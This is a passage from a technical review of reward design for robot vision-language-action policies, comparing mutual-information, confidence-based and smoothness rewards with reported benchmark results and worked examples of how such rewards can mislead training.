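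constant − ψ(n_s + 1) − ψ(n_a + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. If similar states go with similar actions, the nearest pairs are close by and few other states or actions fall within the distance. If states and actions are unrelated, the search has to go much further to find pairs that match on both, and many states and actions fall within range. Going from 5 of each to 50 of each lowers the contribution by 4.4 nats.

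The estimate depends on the compression, because distances between raw images mean little. Hejna and colleagues found that two other nearest-neighbour formulas ranked demonstrations less well. They leave the constant terms out of their own estimate, so its scores rank demonstrations but don't measure information in bits.

InfoNCE trains a network to pick out the action that belongs to a state from among N candidates. If the average loss on this task is L nats, the mutual information is at least log N − L. Since L can't be negative, the estimate can't exceed log N, which is 8 bits for 256 candidates. The network also often needs around a million samples, whereas robot datasets commonly hold 50 to 300 demonstrations. In tests by Hejna and colleagues, InfoNCE and a related method, MINE, did acceptably on compact simulator states but much worse on images. One or two of their training runs were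 far worse than the others, and a designer without quality labels couldn't tell which.

The designer can compute the log-likelihood ratio log π(a|v,ℓ) − log p(a|v) from the policy's own probabilities. A discrete-action VLA gives the first term directly. The designer can estimate the second by averaging the policy's probabilities over a list of plausible instructions, but the result depends on the list. Leaving the instruction blank takes less compute, but a network that never saw a blank instruction in training may output probabilities that bear little relation to that average.

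Reinforcement learning can also move the policy into states that the compression network or the InfoNCE network never saw.

### Ranking demonstrations with DemInf

DemInf estimates the mutual information between states S and actions A:

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

A low H(A|S) means the state largely determines the action, which makes demonstrations easier to imitate. Rewarding low H(A|S) alone comes close to rewarding the policy's confidence. A high H(A) means the actions are varied. Without the H(A) term, a dataset in which the robot did the same thing everywhere would get the best score. Each demonstration's score is the average contribution of its state-action pairs, and the designer discards the lowest-scoring demonstrations.

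Hejna and colleagues tested DemInf on datasets with human quality labels. In a real dish-rack task, half of the 80 demonstrations contained deliberate mistakes such as dropped objects and jerky detours, and DemInf separated good demonstrations from bad ones as well as the labels did. In a simulated task of moving a can between bins, policies trained on the filtered demonstrations did over 10% better than policies trained on all 300. In a task of placing a nut on a peg, DemInf was the only method tested that produced better policies than training on all the data.

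On two tasks with a physical arm, the half of the demonstrations that DemInf selected produced better policies than a random half. But for putting a pen in a cup, training on all 60 demonstrations worked slightly better than filtering. These comparisons used 15 trials per policy, too few to settle small differences.

DemInf assumes that every demonstration succeeded. Hejna and colleagues warn that if some failed, it can give a high score to a demonstration that makes no progress, because a robot that pauses for a long time in one position has very predictable actions. The H(A) term only partly prevents this, because it measures the variety of actions across the whole dataset, and one motionless demonstration barely changes it. They recommend removing pauses and checking that every demonstration completes the task.

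They also expect problems with mixtures of tasks, because the method might keep only the easiest ones. Task difficulty would then confound the scores, which is a reason to compare them within each task as well as across tasks.

I(S;A) would have further problems as a reward. In good demonstrations of the nut task, the estimate was highest while the arm moved freely and lowest during the grasp, because it is hard to predict exactly when the gripper should close. DemInf avoids this problem by scoring whole demonstrations, but a reward given at every step would be lowest during the grasp. A policy could also score well without touching a drawer by moving the arm in a fixed but varied pattern above the cabinet, because the movements would be diverse and the arm's position would determine each one.

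### When the scene gives the task away

For following instructions, the relevant quantity is I(instruction; action | image). The training data limits how large it can be:

I(ℓ;a|v) = H(ℓ|v) − H(ℓ|a,v) ≤ H(ℓ|v)

If every image of a particular cabinet comes with the instruction to open it, the image already determines the instruction. H(ℓ|v) is then zero, and so is the mutual information between instructions and actions given the image. The network can predict the demonstrator's actions from the image alone, so imitation doesn't train it to use the words. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this information collapse. If ten tasks are equally likely in the same scene, the mutual information can be at most 3.3 bits.

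Robot training data adds to the problem because it varies far less in language than in images and actions. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, point out that a demonstration with T frames contains T images and T actions, but only one instruction.

To see how much the instruction contributes, Lian and colleagues trained a VLA with and without it. The success rates were:

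| Benchmark | Images and instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.7% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks that share one arrangement of objects, so a 9.8% success rate is about what a policy would achieve by guessing the task. In the other LIBERO suites, each scene corresponds to a single task, so a success rate near 99% on LIBERO-Object is no evidence that a policy follows instructions.

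LangForce tries to restore the missing dependence by adding a log-likelihood ratio to the training objective:

log p(ℓ|a,v) − log p(ℓ|v)

The conditional pointwise mutual information between an instruction and an action measures how much better the instruction can be predicted when the action is known as well as the image. By Bayes' rule, it equals log [π(a|v,ℓ) / p(a|v)], where a is the action, v the image and ℓ the instruction. The network passes all information from its vision-language model to its action generator through 64 extra tokens. These tokens come before the instruction in one pass, where they can draw only on the image, and after it in a second pass, where they can draw on both. The training loss combines the errors in predicting the demonstrator's actions in both passes and subtracts 0.1 times this log ratio.

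A network can raise such a ratio by getting worse at predicting the instruction from the image, without improving its actions. Lian and colleagues prevent this with a stop-gradient, so training treats the second term as a constant and can't lower it to gain reward.

One difference between the implementation and the formula is that the tokens standing in for the action in the ratio come from the image-only pass. The network computes these tokens from the image, so they can't contain anything about the instruction that the image lacks, and their exact conditional mutual information with the instruction, given the image, is zero. The results below are evidence that the training method works, but weaker evidence that mutual information is the reason.

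On four tasks in the SimplerEnv simulator, LangForce raised the average success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the extra tokens without the new objective raised it only to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the objective. On RoboCasa, the rate rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. With a real arm and four kinds of vegetable, successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120 trials. With a single block in a colour absent from training, they rose from 2 to 9 out of 30 trials.

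LangForce is a training objective for imitation, not a reinforcement learning reward. The policy doesn't learn by trial and error, and most of the loss still measures how closely it copies the demonstrator. A policy that did the opposite of its instructions would therefore be penalized for its large imitation error, however informative its actions were about those instructions. Reinforcement learning on mutual information alone would lack this penalty.

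Lian and colleagues regard better data as the more fundamental solution. They recommend raising H(ℓ|v) itself by collecting demonstrations in ambiguous scenes, where several tasks are possible and only the instruction determines which one is right.

### Instructions that a policy encodes but does not follow

Looking inside the network for the instruction isn't enough to avoid these problems, as Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They took four policies that succeeded on at least 98% of LIBERO-Object tasks, kept each scene unchanged, and changed the instruction to name another object that was visible and within reach. The policies went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in only 0.5 to 13.0%. Two of the policies also ran on physical robots, where they completed the new task in 5.8% and 3.3% of trials.

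The policies did react to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, the success rate of one policy, π0.5, fell from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal and from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object. But the policies rarely changed their behaviour to follow a valid new instruction.

Jiang and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the object named in the instruction from the network's internal values. The probes were almost perfectly accurate for both policies tested, before and after fine-tuning. This is not very surprising, because the probes used values from the part of the network that processes the instruction's words, but it rules out the possibility that fine-tuning had erased the object's name there.

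The mutual information between the instruction and the network's internal values is high, but the mutual information between the instruction and the chosen object is low. Information can be lost between the internal values and the choice of object. A reward for information inside the network could therefore rise while the robot kept picking up the wrong object.

Two other measurements suggest where the instruction's influence weakens. By an attention-based measure, instruction tokens made up 26 to 28% of the input to π0.5's action generator on LIBERO, about 10% on the real robot, and under 2% on RoboTwin. After fine-tuning, the model's internal values grouped more by scene and less by the object named in the instruction. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that either finding causes the failure.

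Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, ran the reverse test, keeping the instruction fixed and changing the image. Their policy had learned short movements such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left. With the matching image, it moved in the instructed direction in 98% of 100 cases. This fell to 63% with a blank image (chance is 50%) and to 35% with an image from a movement in the opposite direction, so the policy followed the conflicting image more often than the instruction.

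Both tests involve changing an input and observing the behaviour, which gives more direct evidence of control than a probe does. The test by Jiang and colleagues also checks whether the robot took the correct object, which mutual information alone doesn't measure.

### Mutual information as part of a reward

Reinforcement learning researchers had already used mutual information in rewards before Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to false positives in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. False positives are rewards for behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction. The paper studied games in which an agent was rewarded based on how similar its behaviour was to a written instruction. These rewards often came at the wrong moment. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the agent has to fetch a key, it was even rewarded for falling off cliffs.

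Huang and colleagues argued that such false positives do more harm than missed successes. To test this, they built one artificial reward that left out some subgoals and another that rewarded every subgoal but also gave small one-off bonuses in the wrong places. The second led to worse learning.

Their remedy, BiMI, pays at most one reward per instruction:

r = max(1[similarity ≥ threshold] − p(ℓ), 0)

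The bracket is 1 if the similarity reaches a high threshold and 0 otherwise. The term p(ℓ) is the fraction of time steps at which the detector for that instruction fired during the previous round of training. If the detector for "climb the ladder" fired at 60% of time steps, the reward for a detection is 0.4. If it fired at 5%, the reward is 0.95. The formula simplifies log p(ℓ|τ) − log p(ℓ), the pointwise mutual information between the instruction and the trajectory τ.

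With one of their two similarity models, the scores in three games were as follows, where higher is better:

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Thresholded similarity | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

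The mutual information term helped in two games and hurt in Crafter, where every reward based on similarity did worse than no added reward. The term may have hurt because it also penalises real successes. If the agent fulfils an instruction often, the detector fires often and the reward shrinks. The large gain in *Montezuma's Revenge* appeared only when the term was combined with a bonus for exploring new situations.

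To reduce false positives, the later robot reward models RoboReward and Robometer learn from videos paired with the wrong instruction instead of including a mutual information term in their rewards. A designer can still compare instructions at scoring time by taking Robometer's score for a rollout under the real instruction and subtracting its score under a competing one. Like a likelihood ratio, this difference should be high when the rollout fits the real instruction better.

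Luo and colleagues tried this on 3,584 recorded attempts at the drawer task. Robometer's scores fell sharply when the instruction was to pick up a cup, so the model could distinguish different kinds of task. But naming the wrong drawer raised the scores of attempts that had opened the correct drawer and barely changed the scores of those that had opened the wrong one. The difference therefore usually ranked successes below wrong-object failures, with an AUROC of 0.19. A policy trained on this difference would have an incentive to open the wrong drawer, much like the policy that always does the opposite. Luo and colleagues conclude that the reward model would need training data showing the same action on different objects.

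*MIRL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mutual information reward outside robotics. A vision-language model describes an image before answering a question about it. The model receives more reward for the description if its words are more probable with the image than without it, up to a cap. It receives a separate reward for a correct answer.

Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 68.4% with the correctness reward alone, 68.8% in the setting labelled as mutual information only, and 70.2% with both. All three versions also used mutual information to choose which descriptions to continue, so the comparison tests only its use as a reward. On general questions about images, the correctness reward alone did best, with 65.2% against 63.5% for the combination. The setting labelled as mutual information only raised the mutual information score fastest but did not give the highest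 accuracy. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that the mutual information reward mainly stabilises training and helps the model learn the output format, and that it has yet to be validated for embodied AI.

No published experiment seems to have fine-tuned a robot policy by reinforcement learning with the mutual information between its instructions and its actions as a reward. The robot results for DemInf and LangForce come from imitation learning, and the reinforcement learning results for BiMI and MIRL come from games and questions about images. It is therefore unknown whether such a reward would improve a robot's success rate, or how quickly a policy would learn to game it.

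There is little reason to try rewarding shared information in the drawer task. Estimating that information reliably requires knowing which drawer the robot opened in each rollout, and a designer who knows that and the instruction can reward opening the correct drawer directly.

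## Rewarding the policy's own confidence

Estimating mutual information takes an extra network or a list of competing instructions. Confidence is easier to measure, because a discrete-action policy already computes a probability for every possible action before the robot moves. If confident rollouts tend to succeed, a designer could reward confidence instead of using success flags, reward models or human labels.

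### Measures of confidence

The mean action log-probability measures how likely the policy's actual choices were. For a rollout of T steps it is

c = (1/T) Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t)

where s_t is the input at step t and a_t is the action taken. It is zero if the policy was certain of every action, and it becomes more negative as the actions become less likely. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Instincts*, use this score for discrete-action VLAs. They divide by T because a plain sum falls with every extra step and so favours short rollouts.

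Entropy and self-certainty depend on the whole distribution over actions. Low entropy means high confidence, so a confidence reward uses its negative. Self-certainty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution and the policy's own. With |A| possible actions it is

self-certainty = −(1/|A|) Σ_i log(|A| · π(i))

It is zero when all actions are equally likely and grows without limit as the unlikely actions become less likely.

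The measures can disagree, as this constructed example with four actions shows (all values in nats):

| Action probabilities | Log-probability of the likeliest action | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | −0.36 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.71 | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 2.08 |

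The policy in the third row splits its probability between reaching for the upper drawer and the middle one. It is more confident than the policy in the second row when measured by entropy or self-certainty, but less confident when measured by log-probability.

These rewards also affect training differently. The log-probability depends on the action taken, so it directly favours likely actions. Entropy and self-certainty at a given step are the same whichever action the policy takes there, so under PPO, which treats rewards as fixed numbers, they favour actions that lead to later situations where the policy is certain.

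For flow-based VLAs, Chen and colleagues use πRL, the reformulation that makes action probabilities computable. They choose one refinement step, in which the policy draws each number from a bell curve, and take the logarithm of the curve's height at each value drawn. They add these logarithms over the numbers in each action chunk, and the average of these sums over the chunks in the rollout is the score. The score is high when the curves are narrow or the draws land near their centres. If every curve had the same width, the score would only measure how close the draws came to the centres.

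### Whether confident rollouts succeed

Chen and colleagues compared confidence with success in 2,000 LIBERO rollouts by OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA. Rollouts with a higher mean log-probability succeeded more often. The relationship also appeared in a weak policy that succeeded about 17% of the time on LIBERO-Long, and in another discrete-action model, StarVLA. For GR00T, which generates continuous actions, the most confident rollouts in a set of 2,000 succeeded 96% of the time, compared with about 64% for the whole set. Easy tasks could produce part of this correlation by raising both confidence and success.

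Imitation doesn't train a policy's action probabilities to predict success. The two are still linked, plausibly because a policy tends to be confident in familiar situations, where it also tends to succeed, as Zollo and Zemel (2025) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Confidence no longer indicates likely success when a robot misses a handle and then confidently performs the pulling motion that usually follows.

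*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) found no useful link between confidence and success in the original OpenVLA. It measured confidence as the model's top probability for the least certain of the seven numbers in each action, averaged over the first 130 and the first 260 steps of LIBERO-Long tasks. The AUROC was 0.45, which is indistinguishable from chance with 58 successes and 42 failures.

The two experiments use different models and confidence measures, and they also count different steps. Godwin compared rollouts after the same number of steps, whereas Chen and colleagues averaged until the environment ended the rollout. If a simulator ends each rollout on success, failures run longer, and their averages include more of the hesitant movement after something has gone wrong. This would make confidence look more predictive than it was before the outcome was decided.

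Godwin also used recorded outcomes to train the policy to be more confident in successful rollouts than in failed ones. This made confidence a better indicator of success, with the AUROC of the same score rising to 0.73, but it didn't make the robot better at its tasks. The average success rate over three training runs went from 58% to 55%.

### What happens when confidence is the only reward

The closed form for the KL penalty shows what such a reward does. Suppose the reward is the log-probability of the whole rollout under the frozen initial policy π0. Substituting r(τ) = log π0(τ) gives

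π_β(τ) = π0(τ) · exp(log π0(τ)/β) / Z = π0(τ)^(1 + 1/β) / Z

The optimal policy is therefore the initial policy raised to a power greater than one and rescaled, and this formula has no term for the task.

Suppose a policy told to open the middle drawer opens the upper one 60% of the time and the middle one 40% of the time, and makes each movement in just one way. At β = 0.5, the power is 3, so the probability of opening the wrong drawer rises to 0.6³/(0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.216/0.280, or about 77%. At β = 0.1, it reaches 99%. If the middle drawer had started at 60% instead, the same reward at β = 0.5 would have raised the success rate to 77%, because training makes the most likely behaviour more likely, whether or not it is correct.

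Sharpening applies to individual rollouts, so even a policy that usually succeeds can get worse. For example, a policy might open the correct drawer 60% of the time, in six equally likely ways, and the wrong one 40% of the time, in a single way. Cubing each rollout's probability gives a total of 6 × 0.1³ = 0.006 for success and 0.4³ = 0.064 for failure. After normalization, the wrong drawer gets 91% of the probability, because each successful rollout was less likely than the failed one.

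In practice the confidence score usually comes from the current policy, which makes the effect stronger. The objective then simplifies to

(1 − β) · average of log π(τ) + β · average of log π0(τ)

With β at 1 or below, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single most likely rollout, so the drawer policy would open the upper drawer every time. Averaging the log-probability over a rollout's steps makes the reward smaller, so the same β sharpens the policy less, but likely rollouts still get higher rewards.

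Chen and colleagues used the mean log-probability as the only reward on LIBERO-Long. The success rate rose from 86.5% to about 90% by epoch 60, then fell to 84–85%. They conclude that raw confidence alone is not an adequate reward for stable training. They explain that several rollouts in a group may all succeed with different confidence scores. A success flag would give them all an advantage of zero, but a confidence reward penalizes the less confident ones even though they succeeded. A designer without a success signal also couldn't tell that training should stop at epoch 60.

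Research on language models supports this account, although its results come from text rather than robot movements. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested five rewards based on a model's own certainty or on agreement among its answers in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* Accuracy in mathematics rose and then fell, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings they found. They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong.

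In the language-model experiments, overconfident models gave very short answers when rewarded for the product of their word probabilities, and repeated themselves when rewarded for low entropy. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), certainty rewards helped early on, but by step 100 they had shortened responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 under ordinary GRPO. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that self-certainty alone reduced a model's answers to templates of about 100 tokens. A robot policy might similarly stop early or repeat one small movement.

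### Copying the most confident rollouts

Chen and colleagues propose T2VLA, which uses the policy's confidence to choose examples instead of rewarding confidence directly. The policy attempts each instruction eight times. The most confident attempt becomes the local expert, and a global pool keeps the five most confident local experts so far for that instruction. The more closely a rollout's movements resemble these examples, the higher its reward.

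Dynamic time warping measures the resemblance while allowing for differences in pace. For two action sequences a and b, of lengths M and T, it fills a table of distances:

d(i,j) = ‖a_i − b_j‖ + min[d(i−1,j), d(i,j−1), d(i−1,j−1)]

Each entry adds the distance between two actions to the cheapest way of matching everything before them. One action in a fast rollout can therefore match several in a slow one. The last entry, D, is the total mismatch, which becomes a score between 0 and 1:

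similarity = 1 / [1 + D/max(M,T)]

For example, a mismatch D/max(M,T) of 0.25 gives a similarity of 0.8. One pair of rollouts followed nearly the same path at different speeds. Comparing their actions point by point gave a similarity of 0.69, and time warping gave 0.95.

The reward combines the two kinds of example:

r = w · (similarity to the local expert) + (1 − w) · (highest similarity to the pool) − KL penalty

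The weight w shows where the local expert's confidence lies between the lowest and highest in the pool. If the pool ranges from −1.2 to −0.8 and the local expert scores −0.9, w is 0.75. When the newest batch is less confident, the older examples count more. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages.

Chen and colleagues report these success rates:

| Policy and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
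| OpenVLA-OFT, four LIBERO suites | 91.0% | 97.2% |
| π0, four LIBERO suites | 57.7% | 81.9% |
| π0.5, four LIBERO suites | 77.1% | 85.1% |
| GR00T, LIBERO-Object | 58.6% | 98.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, five RoboTwin tasks | 37.8% | 59.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with one demonstration per task, LIBERO-Goal | 59.6% | 83.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with one demonstration per task, LIBERO-Long | 17.3% | 11.0% |

The simulators' own success checks produced these figures, so the gains are improvements in the true outcome. Li and colleagues had brought the policy in the first row to 99.1% using a true success flag, and T2VLA achieved about three quarters of that gain without one. However, T2VLA may still have received some outside information, because rollout lengths would partly reveal the outcome if the simulator ended rollouts on success.

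On LIBERO-Long with the full demonstrations, T2VLA reached 95.3%, about ten points above the level the raw confidence reward eventually fell to. Using only the local expert gave 94.5% and using only the pool gave 93.0%, so either kind of example provides most of the benefit. The weighting mattered more, since fixing w at 0.5 made training collapse within 100 epochs, with a reported success rate of 88.3%. A pool of ten examples gave 91.4%, which was worse than a pool of five. Chen and colleagues attribute this to outdated rollouts from earlier in training.

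The loss on LIBERO-Long with one demonstration per task shows how the method fails. In one group of eight rollouts, the most confident one stopped early in the task, while others that went further scored lower. The policy had learned the early part of the task best, so a rollout that stayed there received a high confidence score. Training then rewarded the other rollouts for stopping early too. At a success rate of 17%, about one group in five would contain no successes even if every task were equally hard, and the rollout chosen as the expert in such a group would be a failure.

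Chen and colleagues had also found a positive relationship between confidence and success in this setting. Confident rollouts can succeed more often in general even when the most confident rollout in a group, which is the one T2VLA copies, usually fails.

Another weakness of the similarity score is that it compares the robot's movements, not their effects. A gripper that closes a centimetre short of the handle follows almost the same path as one that grasps it, so the two can receive almost the same reward. And if the most confident rollout opens the upper drawer, other rollouts get a higher reward for doing the same, whether or not that was the task.

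### Adding confidence to a success reward

Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, keep the success flag and add self-certainty to it. Their method, VLLR, fine-tunes a policy that chooses among 20 discrete actions in CHORES, a simulated benchmark of household tasks such as finding a mug and picking it up. During PPO fine-tuning the reward is

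R = 0.1 · self-certainty + 10 · success

The larger weight on success is meant to stop the policy from becoming confident in mistakes. VLLR also uses progress estimates from a vision-language model to initialise PPO's baseline network before fine-tuning begins. Yong and colleagues tested the two additions separately and together:

| Task | Success reward only | With self-certainty | With progress initialisation | With both |
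|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and pick up an object | 65.2% | 69.2% | 68.0% | 70.7% |
| Find an object | 85.0% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| Find an object by its function | 79.7% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 90.1% |

Self-certainty helped on all three tasks, and the best checkpoint came after about 30 million steps instead of 50 million. But progress initialisation gave almost the same gains, and using both added little. The policy may have benefited from almost any sensible extra guidance rather than from confidence in particular. Most of the overall improvement came from the success reward, which on its own raised the imitation policy's success rate on the first task from 14.0% to 65.2%.

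Self-certainty has a hundredth of the weight of success, but the policy earns it at every step and earns the success reward only once. If the policy gives one of its 20 actions a probability of 90% and spreads the rest evenly, its self-certainty is about 2 nats, worth 0.2 per step. After 50 steps, before any discounting of later rewards, this totals 10, as much as a success. Self-certainty is also never negative, so a robot could collect more of it by taking longer. The results show no sign of this, since a score that combines success with speed rose on all three tasks. However, Yong and colleagues report that training collapsed when the weight on self-certainty was too large. Designers should therefore compare the total of each reward over a typical rollout rather than the weights.

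### Replacing the success signal or adding to it

Chen and colleagues argue that a policy's internal signals can replace external rewards. Yong and colleagues think those signals need a success reward to anchor them. The closed form shows what is at stake. This table gives the final success rate for the two-drawer policy at β = 0.5, with a success worth 1 and confidence measured by log π0:

| Initial success rate | Confidence only | Success only | Both |
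|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23% | 83% | 69% |
| 60% | 77% | 92% | 96% |

The success reward prevents the worst result, but adding confidence improves on the success reward alone only when the correct behaviour was already more likely. In the top row, adding confidence still lowers the result by 14 points. VLLR's results don't show whether the success reward is necessary, because every variant includes it.

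The evidence for replacing success labels with confidence is T2VLA's gains across several models and benchmarks, nearly all with policies that already succeeded at least a third of the time. But initial success rate doesn't fully explain when the method works. T2VLA raised the success rate on RoboTwin's short pot-lifting task from 10.1% to 39.8%, even though it had failed on LIBERO-Long from a higher starting rate. In short tasks, a rollout probably has less opportunity to score as confident by never getting past the beginning. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested the method on physical robots, where avoiding success labels would help the designer most.

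T2VLA failed on LIBERO-Long, but Li and colleagues reached 91.7% with a success flag from practically the same starting point, so a flag remains the better reward where one is available. A designer without a flag can ask a person to judge the most confident rollout from each of a few dozen groups, since T2VLA would teach the policy to copy those rollouts.

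## Rewarding smooth and economical motion

A robot can open the correct drawer but do it badly by rattling the cabinet, overheating a motor or taking a minute instead of three seconds. A success flag gives all these rollouts the same reward, so designers often add terms for the quality of the motion. These terms use only the robot's positions and commands, so they require no labels or reward model, but they also don't measure whether the robot did its task.

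### Jerk, action rate, effort and time

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and software computes it by differencing recorded positions three times. Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Residuals*, use this formula for a gripper at position p_t, recorded every Δt seconds:

jerk_t = ‖p_{t+3} − 3p_{t+2} + 3p_{t+1} − p_t‖ / Δt³

Repeated differencing amplifies measurement noise. If every position has an independent error with standard deviation σ, and positions are sampled at interval Δt, the errors in the four positions used to compute jerk combine to √(1 + 9 + 9 + 1) · σ/Δt³, or about 4.5σ/Δt³, along each axis. At the 0.05-second interval that Yu and colleagues use, a σ of 1 mm adds about 36 m/s³ of false jerk, more than the average jerk of any policy in their main simulated comparison. Halving the interval multiplies the noise by eight. *Perception, assessment, and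 coaching*, a review of camera-based rehabilitation, puts the jitter of lightweight body-tracking models at 3 to 5 mm before filtering, enough to hide a patient's real tremor.

Jerk also depends on speed. If a robot makes the same movement in twice the time, its jerk falls to an eighth, so a low average may only mean that the robot is slow. *On the analysis of movement smoothness*, a paper on human movement, therefore rejects root-mean-square jerk as a measure of smoothness and accepts dimensionless jerk, which corrects for the duration T and the peak speed:

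dimensionless jerk = −(T³ / v_peak²) · ∫ jerk² dt

(The paper prints T⁵, but with peak speed in the denominator the units cancel only for T³.)

Action rate is the average of ‖a_{t+1} − a_t‖² over a rollout. It is computed from the commands rather than the movement, so position noise doesn't enter it directly, but the value depends on how the designer scales the actions.

The usual effort term is the sum of squared joint torques. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024) penalises it to protect the motors and save energy, since torque is proportional to electric current. Discounting often serves to reward faster completion. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a success reward of 1 is worth 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100. Rewards for speed and smoothness conflict, because halving the time of a movement multiplies its jerk by eight.

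### Why fine-tuned policies shake

Reinforcement learning explores by adding random noise to actions. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, explain that some of the resulting jitter happens to earn a high reward, and the policy then learns to reproduce it.

*SmoothVLA* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning OpenVLA with a success flag as the reward raised its average jerk on LIBERO by 7%, from 0.374 m/s³ after imitation learning to 0.402 m/s³. Jerk rose on all four task suites, and most on LIBERO-Long.

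Yu and colleagues found a much larger increase on a simulated assembly task. Their imitation policy succeeded from 37.3% of 150 starting layouts, with an average jerk of 10.0 m/s³. A method that learns corrections to the policy's actions raised the success rate to 90.7% and the jerk to 32.3 m/s³. Their method, ZPRL, instead corrects a compact internal code from which the policy generates its actions. It reached 98.7% success with a jerk of 19.7 m/s³ and no smoothness term. A designer may therefore be able to avoid much of the shaking by changing what the reinforcement learning adjusts.

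### Combining jerk with a success flag

SmoothVLA puts jerk into the reward:

R = success · (1 − 0.2 · mean jerk)

A failed attempt gets no reward, however smooth it is. A success with a mean jerk of 0.35 gets a reward of 0.93, and one with 0.45 gets 0.91. In a GRPO group with three successes of each kind and two failures, the smoother successes have an advantage of 0.60 and the rougher ones 0.55, so jerk hardly matters. If all eight attempts succeed, four of each kind, the advantages become +1 and −1, so jerk determines the advantages once the policy succeeds reliably.

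The formula works only while mean jerk stays below 5 m/s³, because above that a success earns less than a failure. At the 10 m/s³ that Yu and colleagues measured, each success would earn −1. The designer therefore has to choose the factor, here 0.2, to suit the robot and the way jerk is calculated.

On LIBERO-Spatial, the success rate was 85.6% with this reward, 84.5% with the success flag alone and 83.2% with the flag plus random noise. Because the noise shifted the result by 1.3 points, the reward's gain of 1.1 points could be due to chance. The gains were larger in scenes that differed from training. The success rate rose from 48.8% to 61.2% with new backgrounds and from 55.7% to 64.4% with altered layouts. It is unclear why a reward for smoothness would help with new backgrounds.

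Li, Shi and colleagues report that motion became 13.8% smoother than with ordinary reinforcement learning and 4.5% smoother than after imitation. Applied to the averages above, these percentages imply slightly different values for the new policy's jerk, 0.347 and 0.357, but both are lower than the imitation policy's. All the experiments were in simulation.

### What smoothness penalties cost

Some movements require rapid changes of command. *Athena-WBC* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for a simulated 80 kg humanoid to follow recorded human motions such as running and kicking. The standard reward combined accurate tracking with penalties for effort and for abrupt changes in action or torque. A second version removed those penalties but kept the ones for exceeding physical limits, such as the maximum torque. A third version put a smoothness term in the training loss instead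 of the reward.

| Where smoothness enters | Success, general motions | Success, harder motions | Action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties in the reward | 98.18% | 91.81% | 0.54 |
| Nowhere | 99.46% | 95.33% | 1.46 |
| Term in the training loss | 98.95% | 93.39% | 0.56 |

Removing the effort and smoothness penalties cut failures on the harder motions from 8.2% to 4.7%, so the penalties had kept the policy from learning some movements the robot could physically perform. But the actions changed far more from step to step, and the share of their variation at high frequencies rose from 0.9% to 6.3%. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues consider the resulting policy unfit for a real robot. They removed both penalties together, so the comparison doesn't show which one caused the extra failures.

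The term in the third row is the squared second difference of the policy's average action μ:

‖μ_{t+1} − 2μ_t + μ_{t−1}‖²

The penalty is zero when the action changes at a constant rate, so a large, steady movement is not penalised. This version kept roughly half of the improvement in success at nearly the original action rate. One possible reason is that a policy has to discover the benefit of a reward penalty by random exploration, as Xie and colleagues point out, whereas a loss term adjusts the network directly. However, the penalty also changed form when it moved from the reward to the loss. A different loss term, which penalises any change between consecutive actions, left the action rate at 0.85.

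How much harm a penalty does also depends on the movement. Xie and colleagues tried three weights for an action-change penalty in the reward. With the heaviest, their simulated character learned smooth walking and table-tennis footwork but failed to learn a backflip. *NFQ2.0* (2025) added a small energy penalty, a thousandth of the standard penalty per step, for a controller that balances a pole on a cart. The controller moved visibly less, and its largest deviation from the target grew only slightly.

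### Earning the quality reward without the task

When the reward is a success flag minus a motion penalty, a policy that rarely succeeds can often raise its reward most easily by moving less, because standing still is perfectly smooth.

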